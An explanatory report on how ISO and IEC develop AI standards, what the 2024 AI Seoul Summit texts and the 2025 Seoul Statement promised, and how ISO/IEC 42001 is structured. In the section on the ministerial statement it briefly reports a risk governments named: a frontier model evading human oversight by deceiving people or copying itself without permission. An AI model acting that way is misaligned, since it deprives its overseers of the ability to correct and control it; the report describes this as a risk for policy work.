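# International AI safety standards: how ISO makes them, what the 2024 Seoul summit promised, and what AI safety institutes can contribute

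## How ISO and IEC make a standard

International AI safety standards are documents in which experts from many countries agree on how to describe, build, test and manage AI so that it does less harm. Companies follow them by choice, auditors check companies against them, and lawmakers borrow from them for technical detail in statutes. Two organisations in Geneva, ISO and IEC, publish many of the best-known ones. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to promote such standards and speed up the science behind them. Governments can speed up the standards themselves only as far as the ISO and IEC procedure allows, and a text normally goes through several rounds of drafting, comment and voting by countries.

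### The organisations and their members

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, was founded in 1947 and develops standards for almost every industry. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page in a reseller's catalogue, describes ISO as an independent, non-governmental body with experts from more than 170 member countries. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. Unlike them, ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is a United Nations agency with governments as members. It publishes its own technical recommendations, including some on AI.

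ISO and IEC both cover computing, so they share the work in a joint technical committee, JTC 1. According to the *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), JTC 1 has 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, with more than 500 standards in development. ISO and IEC created its AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017, and the members first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42's work ranges from vocabulary and data quality to trustworthiness, testing and the governance of AI inside organisations. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, and Wael Diab, also from the United States, is chair until the end of 2027.

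SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, with 6 published documents and 22 in development. iTeh Standards now lists 45 published documents, while ISO counts 59 SC 42 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries attended SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. New projects also keep arriving. At its two meetings in 2024, the committee decided to hold ten ballots on proposed documents, by a count of the resolutions in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

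One national body represents each country in SC 42 and casts its single vote. ANSI votes for the United States, for example, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) votes for the United Kingdom. A company has no vote, however many engineers it sends. The national body settles the country's position through a mirror committee, a domestic group of companies, universities, ministries and other interested groups that follows one international committee and comments on its drafts. INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* pairs the subcommittees of JTC 1 with their American mirrors; the subcommittee on character sets, for instance, has a counterpart called INCITS/Character Sets and Internationalization. In Britain, BSI has a public page that tracks SC 42's documents through drafting, public comment and approval.

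A national body can join a committee as a participating member, join as an observing member, or not join. Participating members must vote on proposals and drafts and contribute to meetings. A participating member that misses a required vote gets a reminder, and it becomes an observing member if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. Observing members receive the committee's documents and may comment and attend meetings. They may also vote on a standard in its last two ballots, as may national bodies that have not joined the committee.

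Working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint the experts in these groups, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not formally speak for a government or an employer. Some outside organisations take part as liaisons, which can comment but not vote. SC 42's liaisons include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks.

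### From preliminary item to publication

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* set out the procedure for making a standard. The 2026 edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). It replaced the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had used, and took effect on 5 October 2026.

A full International Standard can pass through seven stages. ISO numbers the stages in steps of ten, and committees add decimals to mark a point within a stage. For example, 30.00 is the start of the committee stage.

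| Stage and code | Document | Time for votes or comments | What the project needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (00) | Preliminary work item (PWI) | No fixed period; lapses after 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal (10) | New work item proposal (NP) | 12 weeks, or 8 | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in a small committee) |
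| Preparatory (20) | Working draft (WD) | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee (30) | Committee draft (CD) | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members |
| Enquiry (40) | Draft International Standard (DIS) at ISO; committee draft for vote (CDV) at IEC | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
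| Approval (50) | Final draft International Standard (FDIS) | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication (60) | International Standard | Up to 6 weeks for final corrections | No further vote |

The preliminary stage is optional. Committees use it to study subjects that are not yet mature enough for a timetable, and many of these never become projects.

A proposal can come from a national body, another committee or certain liaison organisations, among others. The proposer must name a project leader and supply at least an outline of the text. The requirement for experts from five countries (in a committee with 17 or more participating members) matters as much as the vote, because a proposal that many countries approve but few will staff does not become a project unless the management board makes an exception. Proposals do not need general support. In October 2024, for example, SC 42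 agreed to put a proposed standard on the quality of generative AI output to ballot over the objections of Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Once the proposal passes, a working group writes a working draft and revises it until its members agree that it is ready to circulate. Countries then comment on the committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. Most of the bargaining over technical content happens at this stage. If the comments reveal serious disagreement, the secretariat circulates another draft, and there is no fixed number of rounds.

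At this point, consensus is a technical term for general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair judges whether it exists, and in a doubtful case may rely on a two-thirds vote of the participating members. In the words of ISO/IEC, "Consensus need not imply unanimity." Opponents have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but no veto. The committee's leadership has considerable discretion because it decides what counts as an important interest. The chair may also skip the committee draft when the working group already agrees.

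At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body in ISO and IEC for a vote. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, and a yes vote cannot be conditional on changes to the text. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the committee can prepare a final draft for one more vote, in which countries accept or reject the text as it stands. Committees can also use a separate, shorter route to adopt a text that an outside organisation has already written.

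The current edition also changed the deadlines. Committees used to choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project and could ask for more time. ISO (2026) still marked a proposal on charging electric road vehicles "SDT 36", for the 36-month standards development track, in a July 2026 list of new work items. ISO (2026) announced the end of these tracks in a circular about the new rules. Every project except a preliminary item now has 36 months from its entry into the work programme to reach the approval stage. ISO's or IEC's central office cancels projects that miss this limit or have not reached the enquiry stage six months before it. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing results with one another does not count towards the limit.

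Of the three years, or about 156 weeks, the normal comment period on a committee draft takes 8 weeks and the enquiry ballot 12. The secretariat may spend up to 16 weeks preparing the enquiry draft and up to 16 more, from the close of that ballot, on the final text. Even at those maximums, about two years remain for writing and argument. A project with little to argue about could move much faster, since it can skip both the committee draft and the final ballot. A slow one might take over six and a half years and still follow the rules, with two years as a preliminary item, four in development with the extension, and several more months for the proposal ballot, the final vote and publication.

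### One ballot in numbers

The two voting thresholds at the enquiry and approval stages apply to different sets of voters. The two-thirds threshold covers only votes from participating members, while the one-quarter limit covers votes from all national bodies. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are excluded from both.

Suppose 30 participating members vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else votes. Twenty-one vote in favour and nine vote against, each negative vote with technical comments. The 70 per cent in favour meets the two-thirds requirement, but the draft fails because the 30 per cent against exceeds the one-quarter limit. With 30 valid votes, a draft can pass with seven negative votes but not eight, so when only participating members vote, it in practice needs at least three-quarters of them in favour.

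If two of the nine opponents had sent no technical comments, their votes would not count, leaving 21 for and 7 against. The draft would then pass, because exactly a quarter of the 28 votes would be against it.

The two-thirds test matters most when countries outside the committee also vote, because it stops them from pushing a text through over the doubts of the countries that took part. If 20 participating members split 13 to 7 in favour of a draft and ten other national bodies all vote yes, only 7 of the 30 votes are negative, which is under a quarter. But only 65 per cent of the participating members voted yes, just short of two-thirds, so the draft fails again. When several committees share a working group, only the lead committee's participating members count towards the two-thirds for its drafts, according to a note by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) on a 2026 decision by ISO's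 management board.

If an enquiry ballot fails, the committee can revise the draft and hold another vote, return the draft to the committee stage, or cancel the project. It can also reissue the text as a draft technical specification, a type of document that is easier to approve.

### Types of document and their purposes

An International Standard is the hardest type of document to approve. A committee may instead publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when a draft has failed as a full standard. A technical specification can contain requirements, so a company can claim to comply with it. It needs the approval of only two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and the one-quarter limit on negative votes does not apply. The 21-to-9 vote that defeated the International Standard would be enough to approve the same text as a technical specification. However,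 a technical specification has a weaker claim to agreement, because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications that offer different technical solutions, provided they do not contradict an existing International Standard.

A technical report contains only information, such as a survey of methods or a collection of examples. It cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so there is nothing in it to comply with. Publishing one takes a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The letters TS or TR before a document's number identify it as a technical specification or a technical report, and a document without them is usually a full standard.

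The type of document tells a reader how much agreement lies behind it, but not what it is for. Standards have five broad purposes:

- Terminology standards fix the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI concepts.
- Process standards describe how an organisation should do its work, such as managing an AI system from design to retirement.
- Measurement standards describe how to test or score something, so that two laboratories can compare results.
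- Product performance standards set a level that a product has to reach, such as the impact a helmet must absorb.
- Interface standards let separate products work together, as a plug fits a socket or two programs exchange data in a common format.

In AI, where people often speak of a "standard test", it is easy to confuse a standard for measuring performance with one that requires a minimum level of it. The scope of SC 42's project ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to choose, apply and interpret measures of the quality of results from systems that process human language. It does not include a score that a system must achieve, so two companies could both follow the finished standard and one could still sell a far less accurate product. None of the many projects in SC 42's 2024 resolutions has a title indicating that it sets a minimum level of performance for an AI product. The committee has concentrated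 on terminology, processes and methods of measurement, which countries can agree on without first agreeing how safe AI must be.

### A timetable from SC 42

SC 42 met in Seoul from 22 to 26 April 2024, a month before the government summit in the same city. Its resolutions from that week changed five project timeframes, four to 36 months and one, for ISO/IEC 23282, to 24 months. Under that project's new timetable, the enquiry ballot (stage 40.00), which is the first formal vote of all countries, would start on 5 December 2024. Publication (stage 60.00) was planned for ten months later, on 5 October 2025.

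ISO/IEC TS 17847, a technical specification on verification and validation, shows how such dates can slip. Verification and validation are the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. SC 42 had agreed to put the proposal to ballot in April 2022. In Seoul in April 2024, it moved the project to a 36-month schedule, with comments on a committee draft from 30 July 2024 and publication on 30 July 2025. By October 2024, the members had requested a nine-month extension and a new publication date of 10 July 2026, more than eleven months after the date set in April. SC 42 also moved the project into a new series on testing AI, as ISO/IEC TS 42119-3.

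The last of those dates is more than four years after the decision to hold a ballot. The proposal began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The resolutions give no reason for the delay, so it is unclear whether the cause was technical difficulty, disagreement or a shortage of experts' time. But the case shows that a short ballot for a technical specification saves little time if the drafting takes years.

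Simpler documents also fell behind schedule. In Seoul the committee registered a technical report on use cases of human-machine teaming, a collection of examples with no requirements, and planned to publish it by 26 April 2025. Six months later it moved the date to 30 April 2026. Members sometimes objected to such changes, as the United Kingdom did in October 2024 to a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods and a longer timeframe for a standard on the quality of AI systems.

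The October 2026 rules are stricter, allowing the single extension only for International Standards and their amendments, not for technical specifications or reports. A project like TS 17847 would now have to meet its 36-month limit or face cancellation. That should reduce the number of projects that run late. It could also lead committees to write narrower texts, or to spend a long time on preliminary study before the time limit starts to run.

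### Review, price and legal force

ISO and IEC have long reviewed each International Standard at least every five years after publication. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 was planning for the 2027 review of ISO/IEC 22989, which was published in 2022. From 1 May 2027, each document will instead carry a stability date, the year until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, that date may be at most five years away. Before then, the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A confirmation can last up to 12 years, which would be a very long time for a text on AI. The committee may act earlier, but a full revision goes through the drafting and voting stages again, with the same 36-month limit.

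Reading a standard usually costs money, because ISO and IEC hold the copyright and sell most of their documents, and national bodies sell the versions they adopt. Free access is an exception that a committee has to request. In Seoul, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 supported a request to make an amendment to its terminology standard free. Working drafts are even harder to see, because the committee's working area requires a user account. A researcher outside the system may therefore have little chance to criticise a standard before publication unless the national body opens the draft for comment.

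Standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts can require or encourage their use. A legislator can order companies to follow a named standard. More often, the law sets a general goal, such as adequate risk management, and accepts compliance with a standard as one way to meet it. The European Union's AI Act does this through standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity. A buyer can also require a standard by contract, as when a ministry buys software only from suppliers who meet it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade adds some pressure to use International Standards by giving them a special status.

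In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, recommends that governments refer more often to international standards in laws and public purchasing, instead of using separate national technical rules, which raise the cost of selling abroad. The chamber concedes that standard-setting is often slower than AI development, but argues that new standards can be more responsive than regulation. TS 17847 offers little support for that view, because its planned path from proposal to publication was longer than the roughly three years between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act in 2021 and the law's adoption in 2024.

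### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and researches its safety. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Several other countries have followed, and some of the institutes have worked together in an international network since November 2024. The institutes design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, sometimes before a company releases the model. This work could supply the measurement methods that SC 42 needs, but the institutes have no vote there, and none is among the 29 outside organisations on ISO's list of liaisons to the committee. An institute's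 experts normally join a working group when their country's national body appoints them.

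## What was promised in Seoul in 2024 and in 2025

Governments set out what they wanted from these institutes at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed a first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Seoul summit produced four texts: a declaration by national leaders, an annex to it on the science of AI safety, a longer statement by ministers, and a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The governments mentioned international standards only in the annex, in eight words.

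In December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued their own statement in Seoul. It and the annex have different authors and contain different promises, but people often confuse them because both have "Seoul Statement" in their names and concern AI and standards.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | What it contains on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Nothing |
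| 2024 Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders | An intention to promote international standards |
| Ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union | Nothing, but a plan to work together on guidelines for safety testing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A promise to contribute to international standards and take them into account |
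| 2025 Seoul Statement | 2 December 2025 | ISO, IEC and ITU | Four commitments on how the three organisations develop AI standards |

### The leaders' declaration and its annex

On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and called for more cooperation among them. They also wanted their frameworks for governing AI to be interoperable, meaning that the rules may differ but should work together. The Declaration's list of other international initiatives includes the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, but not ISO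 or IEC. The word "standards" does not appear in the Declaration. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, the leaders mainly repeated what governments had agreed at Bletchley, with interoperability among the few additions.

The annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more specific. The leaders acknowledged that policy needs a reliable and reproducible body of evidence, and they wanted their technical methods to complement one another. They listed possible steps, such as sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating evaluations and data sets together. In the last paragraph, they stated an ambition to develop an international network, which their institutes launched that November.

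The wording is cautious. The leaders "intend" to coordinate, list steps that "may" follow, and qualify the joint work on evaluations with "where appropriate". The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release from the same day, used firmer language, describing an agreement that "has committed nations to work together". But the statement of intent is not a treaty, and it contains no procedure for checking whether a government has done what it intended.

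### Promoting standards or speeding them up

The eight words on standards are in paragraph 2.5, a single sentence listing the leaders' six aims for coordinating their efforts. They intended to work efficiently, define priorities, report progress, make their output more rigorous, "promote the development and adoption of international standards" and, as the last aim, "accelerate" progress on approaches to AI safety that rest on evidence.

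One could read this as a pledge to speed up standards. The last two aims are listed together, and a standard based on good research could count as an evidence-based approach to safety. Governments that want standards for a technology that changes every few months presumably want them soon.

On a narrower reading, the leaders pledged to promote standards and to speed up the science that standards depend on. The grammar supports this reading, because each aim has its own verb, and the object of "accelerate" is evidence-based approaches. The leaders used "accelerate" again in paragraph 3, where it applied to the science of AI safety. The British government, which co-hosted the summit, appears to have understood the text in the same way. In its press release, it wrote about accelerating the science, but said that countries would "align their work on research, standards and testing".

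The narrower reading is more convincing. On that reading, the governments pledged to promote standards and speed up science, and evidence that they kept the promise would include paying for experts to join working groups, referring to finished standards in their laws, or producing test methods that a working group could use. The delays to SC 42's projects later in 2024 would count against them if they had pledged faster standards.

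Better science could still speed up standards indirectly. Members of a working group will hesitate to standardise a test until they have reason to think that different laboratories get similar results from it. If several institutes have already run the same test and published the results, the group can start from a method with known strengths and faults. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that consistent measures of risk and benchmarks of safety and reliability were still needed, and that institutes could make progress by pooling their resources. Such work helps when technical uncertainty delays a draft, but much less when countries disagree about whether they want the standard at all.

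Under either reading, the promise is hard to measure. The leaders named no standards body, set no deadline or budget, and chose no measure of progress. They intended to report progress but did not say to whom or how often. "International standards" could mean only documents from ISO, IEC and ITU, or it could include those of professional associations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). "Adoption" is just as vague, since national bodies, companies and legislators can adopt standards in different ways.

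The signatories also could not have decided among themselves how fast ISO and IEC would work. In a ballot of 30 participating members, the ten countries' votes could block an enquiry draft but would be far too few to pass one. The votes belong to national bodies, not governments, and the European Union has no vote.

The pledge in paragraph 2.5 also left each signatory free to oppose a particular proposal while promoting standards in general. All four countries that objected to SC 42's ballot on generative AI output in October 2024 had signed the Statement of Intent five months earlier.

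### The ministers' plan for testing guidelines

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The 27 countries were the ten from the leaders' session and 17 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. China, an active member of both ISO and IEC, is not among the countries listed for either the leaders' session or the ministerial statement.

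The ministers did not use the word "standards", but in paragraph 1.6 they were more concrete than the leaders about testing. They planned for their institutes or similar bodies to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". They also recognised that testing methods must account for different cultures and languages. An English-only test, for example, can miss unsafe answers that a model gives in Swahili or Korean.

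Guidelines of this kind are quicker to produce than an International Standard because a few institutes can write them without a proposal ballot or a vote of all national bodies. The institutes can also revise them whenever models change. But countries outside the group have no say in the text, and the guidelines do not have the special status that World Trade Organization rules give to International Standards. A national body that thinks a guideline is good enough can propose it to SC 42 as the basis for a standard, though the ministers did not mention this possibility. The text then has to go through the usual stages.

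They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would be severe without safeguards. They described two types of dangerous capability. A model might help a terrorist group acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025, which was the only target date the governments set for their own work.

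The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this plan as a first step in a "wider push to develop global standards to address specific AI risks". "Standards" here seems to mean agreed limits on risk, whoever writes them, rather than ISO or IEC documents. The closest term standards bodies have for such a limit is a product performance standard.

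### The companies' commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists them all (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page of the same title (2024) gained more names on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

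The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company also promised to explain its approach in a safety framework published before the summit in France. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later assessed the frameworks of twelve developers.

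The companies addressed standards in the fifth of their eight commitments, promising to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science" on identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This is more direct than the governments' pledge, because a company can contribute to a standard by giving its engineers time for a working group. But taking a standard into account is much weaker than complying with it, since a company could study a standard, decide that it did not suit its models, and still keep the commitment.

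In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a spokesperson for the British technology department said the commitments "set a precedent for global standards on AI safety". Here too, "standards" probably has its everyday meaning of expected conduct. Officials used the word in both senses during the summit, so it is easy to overestimate what the governments agreed to do about the documents that ISO and IEC publish.

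### From the United Nations to the 2025 summit

The 2025 Seoul Statement grew out of a different process, at the United Nations. In September 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report counted 117 AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE by June 2024, up from 58 in 2022. It found that these organisations had no common language and that routine terms such as fairness, safety and transparency often lacked agreed definitions. It recommended an "AI standards exchange" to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate the standards and how they are made, and identify gaps.

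World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in the same month. They asked standards organisations to work together to "promote the development and adoption" of AI standards that are compatible with one another, protect human rights, and help make AI safe, reliable and sustainable. Part of this wording is identical to paragraph 2.5 from Seoul, four months earlier, but there a small group of governments intended to promote standards themselves, rather than asking standards organisations to do it.

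ISO, IEC and ITU responded within weeks, announcing in October 2024 that they would hold an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) described the summit as a direct response to the United Nations. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it would follow a summit in New Delhi in October 2024, as the second in a series meant to help achieve the Compact's objectives.

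The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted the second summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), published on the opening day, the organisers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 participants from 49 countries.

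### The four commitments of the 2025 Seoul Statement

The three organisations issued their statement on the first morning. They committed themselves to:

- include what they call "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, because the effects of AI depend on where and how people use it
- deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
- strengthen an inclusive community of people and organisations that develop and apply AI standards
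- work more closely with governments and companies on capacity building, such as training, so that more countries can benefit from AI.

Face recognition illustrates the first commitment. A purely technical standard might describe how to measure the rate of false matches. A socio-technical one might also cover who has to check a match before the police act on it, and how a person can challenge a mistake.

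The commitments concern how the organisations work, and include no list of standards to write, no dates and no budget. Some would be easy to meet. For example, a few workshops could deepen the understanding of human rights without changing any standard. However, the organisations added that standards for AI should take account of human rights throughout a system's life.

The word "safe" appears once in the standards bodies' 2025 statement, in a list of qualities that a digital future should have. The statement does not mention AI safety institutes or the testing of frontier AI. In 2024 the governments had named the institutes but no standards body. Neither text contains a plan for turning an institute's evaluation into an International Standard.

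The organisations made no promise about speed either, though their leaders had discussed it in public five months earlier. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a July 2025 panel in Geneva with the president of ISO, the head of IEC and Seizo Onoe, the director of ITU's standards bureau. The panellists called for faster and more responsive standards through closer collaboration, and Onoe wanted standards to "keep pace" with AI. ITU's annual governance report for 2025 was more direct, describing procedures that often take 18 to 36 months as too slow for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

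The commitments could even slow the work. Wider participation and a broader range of subjects will probably bring more comments on each committee draft, and the committee has to respond to all of them. But people who join early may also raise objections while the text is still easy to change, which would save time at the enquiry ballot. The 36-month limit that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 is likely to affect the pace of standards more than anything in the Seoul Statement.

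### The AI Standards Exchange Database

The United Nations process also led to a shared catalogue of AI standards. ITU set up the AI Standards Exchange Database with ISO, IEC and other partners, and launched it at the Geneva meeting on 11 July 2025. It then covered more than 700 standards and technical reports from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. By June 2026, it listed more than 870. The total includes drafts and related technical publications, so the increase is not a count of newly completed standards.

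Users can filter the entries by industry, application and the human activity that an AI system automates. They can also see whether a document is in force or still in development. A health ministry could use the database to check which standards for medical AI already exist before it asks for a new one, and a committee could see whether another organisation is working on the same subject. The database holds only descriptions and links, so someone who finds an ISO standard there usually still has to buy it.

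The proposal for an AI standards exchange came from the advisory body's report. ITU credits it to the Global Digital Compact, to which it also traces the database, but the Compact contains only the general call for collaboration. The database provides most of a register of standards, but the advisers also wanted companies, civil society and scientists to help settle what "safety" means and debate whether standards are any good. ITU instead planned a coordination committee made up of standards bodies.

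### Reactions from rights groups and industry

The first reactions to the 2025 statement were favourable, though most came from people who had taken part in the summit. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which promotes human rights in the technology sector, called the statement "an important first step" in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025). It was more critical of existing AI standards, arguing that some refer only to "applicable legal requirements", so the protection they offer depends on each country's law, and that others replace human rights with vaguer words such as "ethics" or "trust". GNI wanted human rights written directly into technical specifications, and support for groups that need help to take part in standards bodies.

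It also described the statement as a commitment to develop standards that are "human-centred, inclusive, and rights-aware". That overstates the commitment on human rights, which is to understand them better. The group concluded that the work of turning the promises into standards still lay ahead.

In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, Bjørn Berge, deputy secretary general of the Council of Europe, praised the statement as an excellent summary of how to achieve responsible AI. But he said that preventing misuse would also take regulation, education and cooperation between governments and companies. The Council, a human rights organisation, was behind the first binding international treaty on AI, which several countries had signed but which was still being ratified. In Berge's view, treaties should supply the legal and ethical foundation, and technical standards the operational detail.

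techUK (2025), a British trade association for technology companies, also welcomed the summit. It saw the summit as a sign that organisations were converging on common standards, which could lower compliance costs for businesses that sell in several countries. That would require countries to adopt the same standards, which the statement does not oblige them to do. Neither techUK nor the Global Network Initiative discussed how long the standards would take.

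A commentator in Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) welcomed the statement's emphasis on how AI affects people outside the laboratory as close to Europe's own approach. The article also noted that large European companies are well represented in standards bodies but start-ups often are not, which makes the promise of an inclusive community harder to keep, at least in Europe. A small company may not be able to spare an engineer for several years of meetings, and the statement provides no funding for those who cannot afford to attend.

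### Follow-up in 2026

ITU took the statement to its advisory group on standardisation, which met in Geneva from 26 to 30 January 2026. It submitted a paper for information that reproduced the four commitments but proposed no new projects to carry them out. Work on training has gone a little further. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, ITU's Bilel Jamoussi said at the launch of the database that capacity-building initiatives would follow in 2026. The database now includes a section of courses on AI standards from several organisations.

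In July 2026, THISDAYLIVE's *ITU Set to Build Trust in AI Behaviour, Identity with Global Standards* (2026) reported an ITU standards initiative on the behaviour and identity of AI. Identity is a growing problem with AI agents because a website or bank may need to know which agent it is dealing with and who the agent is acting for. ITU had included a session on identity management for agents in its July 2025 workshops, before the Seoul Statement, so the initiative may owe more to that work than to the four commitments.

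In the Compact, governments also agreed to hold a high-level meeting on progress during the eighty-second session of the United Nations General Assembly, which opens in September 2027 (ITU, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*). They could use it to ask ISO, IEC and ITU what the call for collaboration on standards has produced. The leaders who signed the 2024 Statement of Intent did not set a date for a review.

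## ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 wrote, is the best-known AI standard that ISO and IEC have published. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI, not for how well an AI system performs. Any organisation can use it, from a developer of large models to a hospital that buys a scheduling tool. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all promised in Seoul to take international standards into account, now hold certificates for it.

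### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months to develop. The project began on 26 August 2020 and reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), a page in a British catalogue of AI standards. People in Britain could read the draft with a free account and comment on it until 2 January 2023. National bodies voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

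SC 42 finished the standard nearly four months late. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) gives the due date as 26 August 2023, exactly three years after the project started. The final vote opened about six weeks after the due date. Under the rules that took effect in October 2026, the project would have needed the one extension allowed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 reached the draft stage. Companies can still apply the standard to chatbots because it prescribes no particular techniques. A standard with detailed tests for the AI systems of 2022 would probably have needed a full revision by now.

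### The management cycle

India adopted the standard without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work. The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, share this structure, so a company that already follows either can extend its procedures to AI.

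The clauses follow what *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) and most management textbooks call the plan-do-check-act cycle. They fit its four steps roughly as follows:

| Step | Clauses | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 (context), 5 (leadership), 6 (planning), 7 (support) | Decide what the management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, plan how to assess and treat risks, and provide competent staff |
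| Do | 8 (operation) | Carry out the assessments and put the chosen safeguards into practice |
| Check | 9 (performance evaluation) | Monitor results, conduct internal audits and have top management review the system |
| Act | 10 (improvement) | Correct failures, look for their causes and improve the system |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. It requires the organisation to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and to define a process for assessing risks. That process must consider the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and how likely they are. A separate impact assessment covers what an AI system could do to people and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes. Management must approve the plan for treating the risks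 and accept any remaining risk.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its present level, such as a manager's approval before each release. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as policy, data and suppliers. One requires a process for reporting concerns, and the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. Another requires event logs at least while the system is in use. Twenty-five of the 38 require the organisation to document something. None sets a maximum error rate or a minimum test score.

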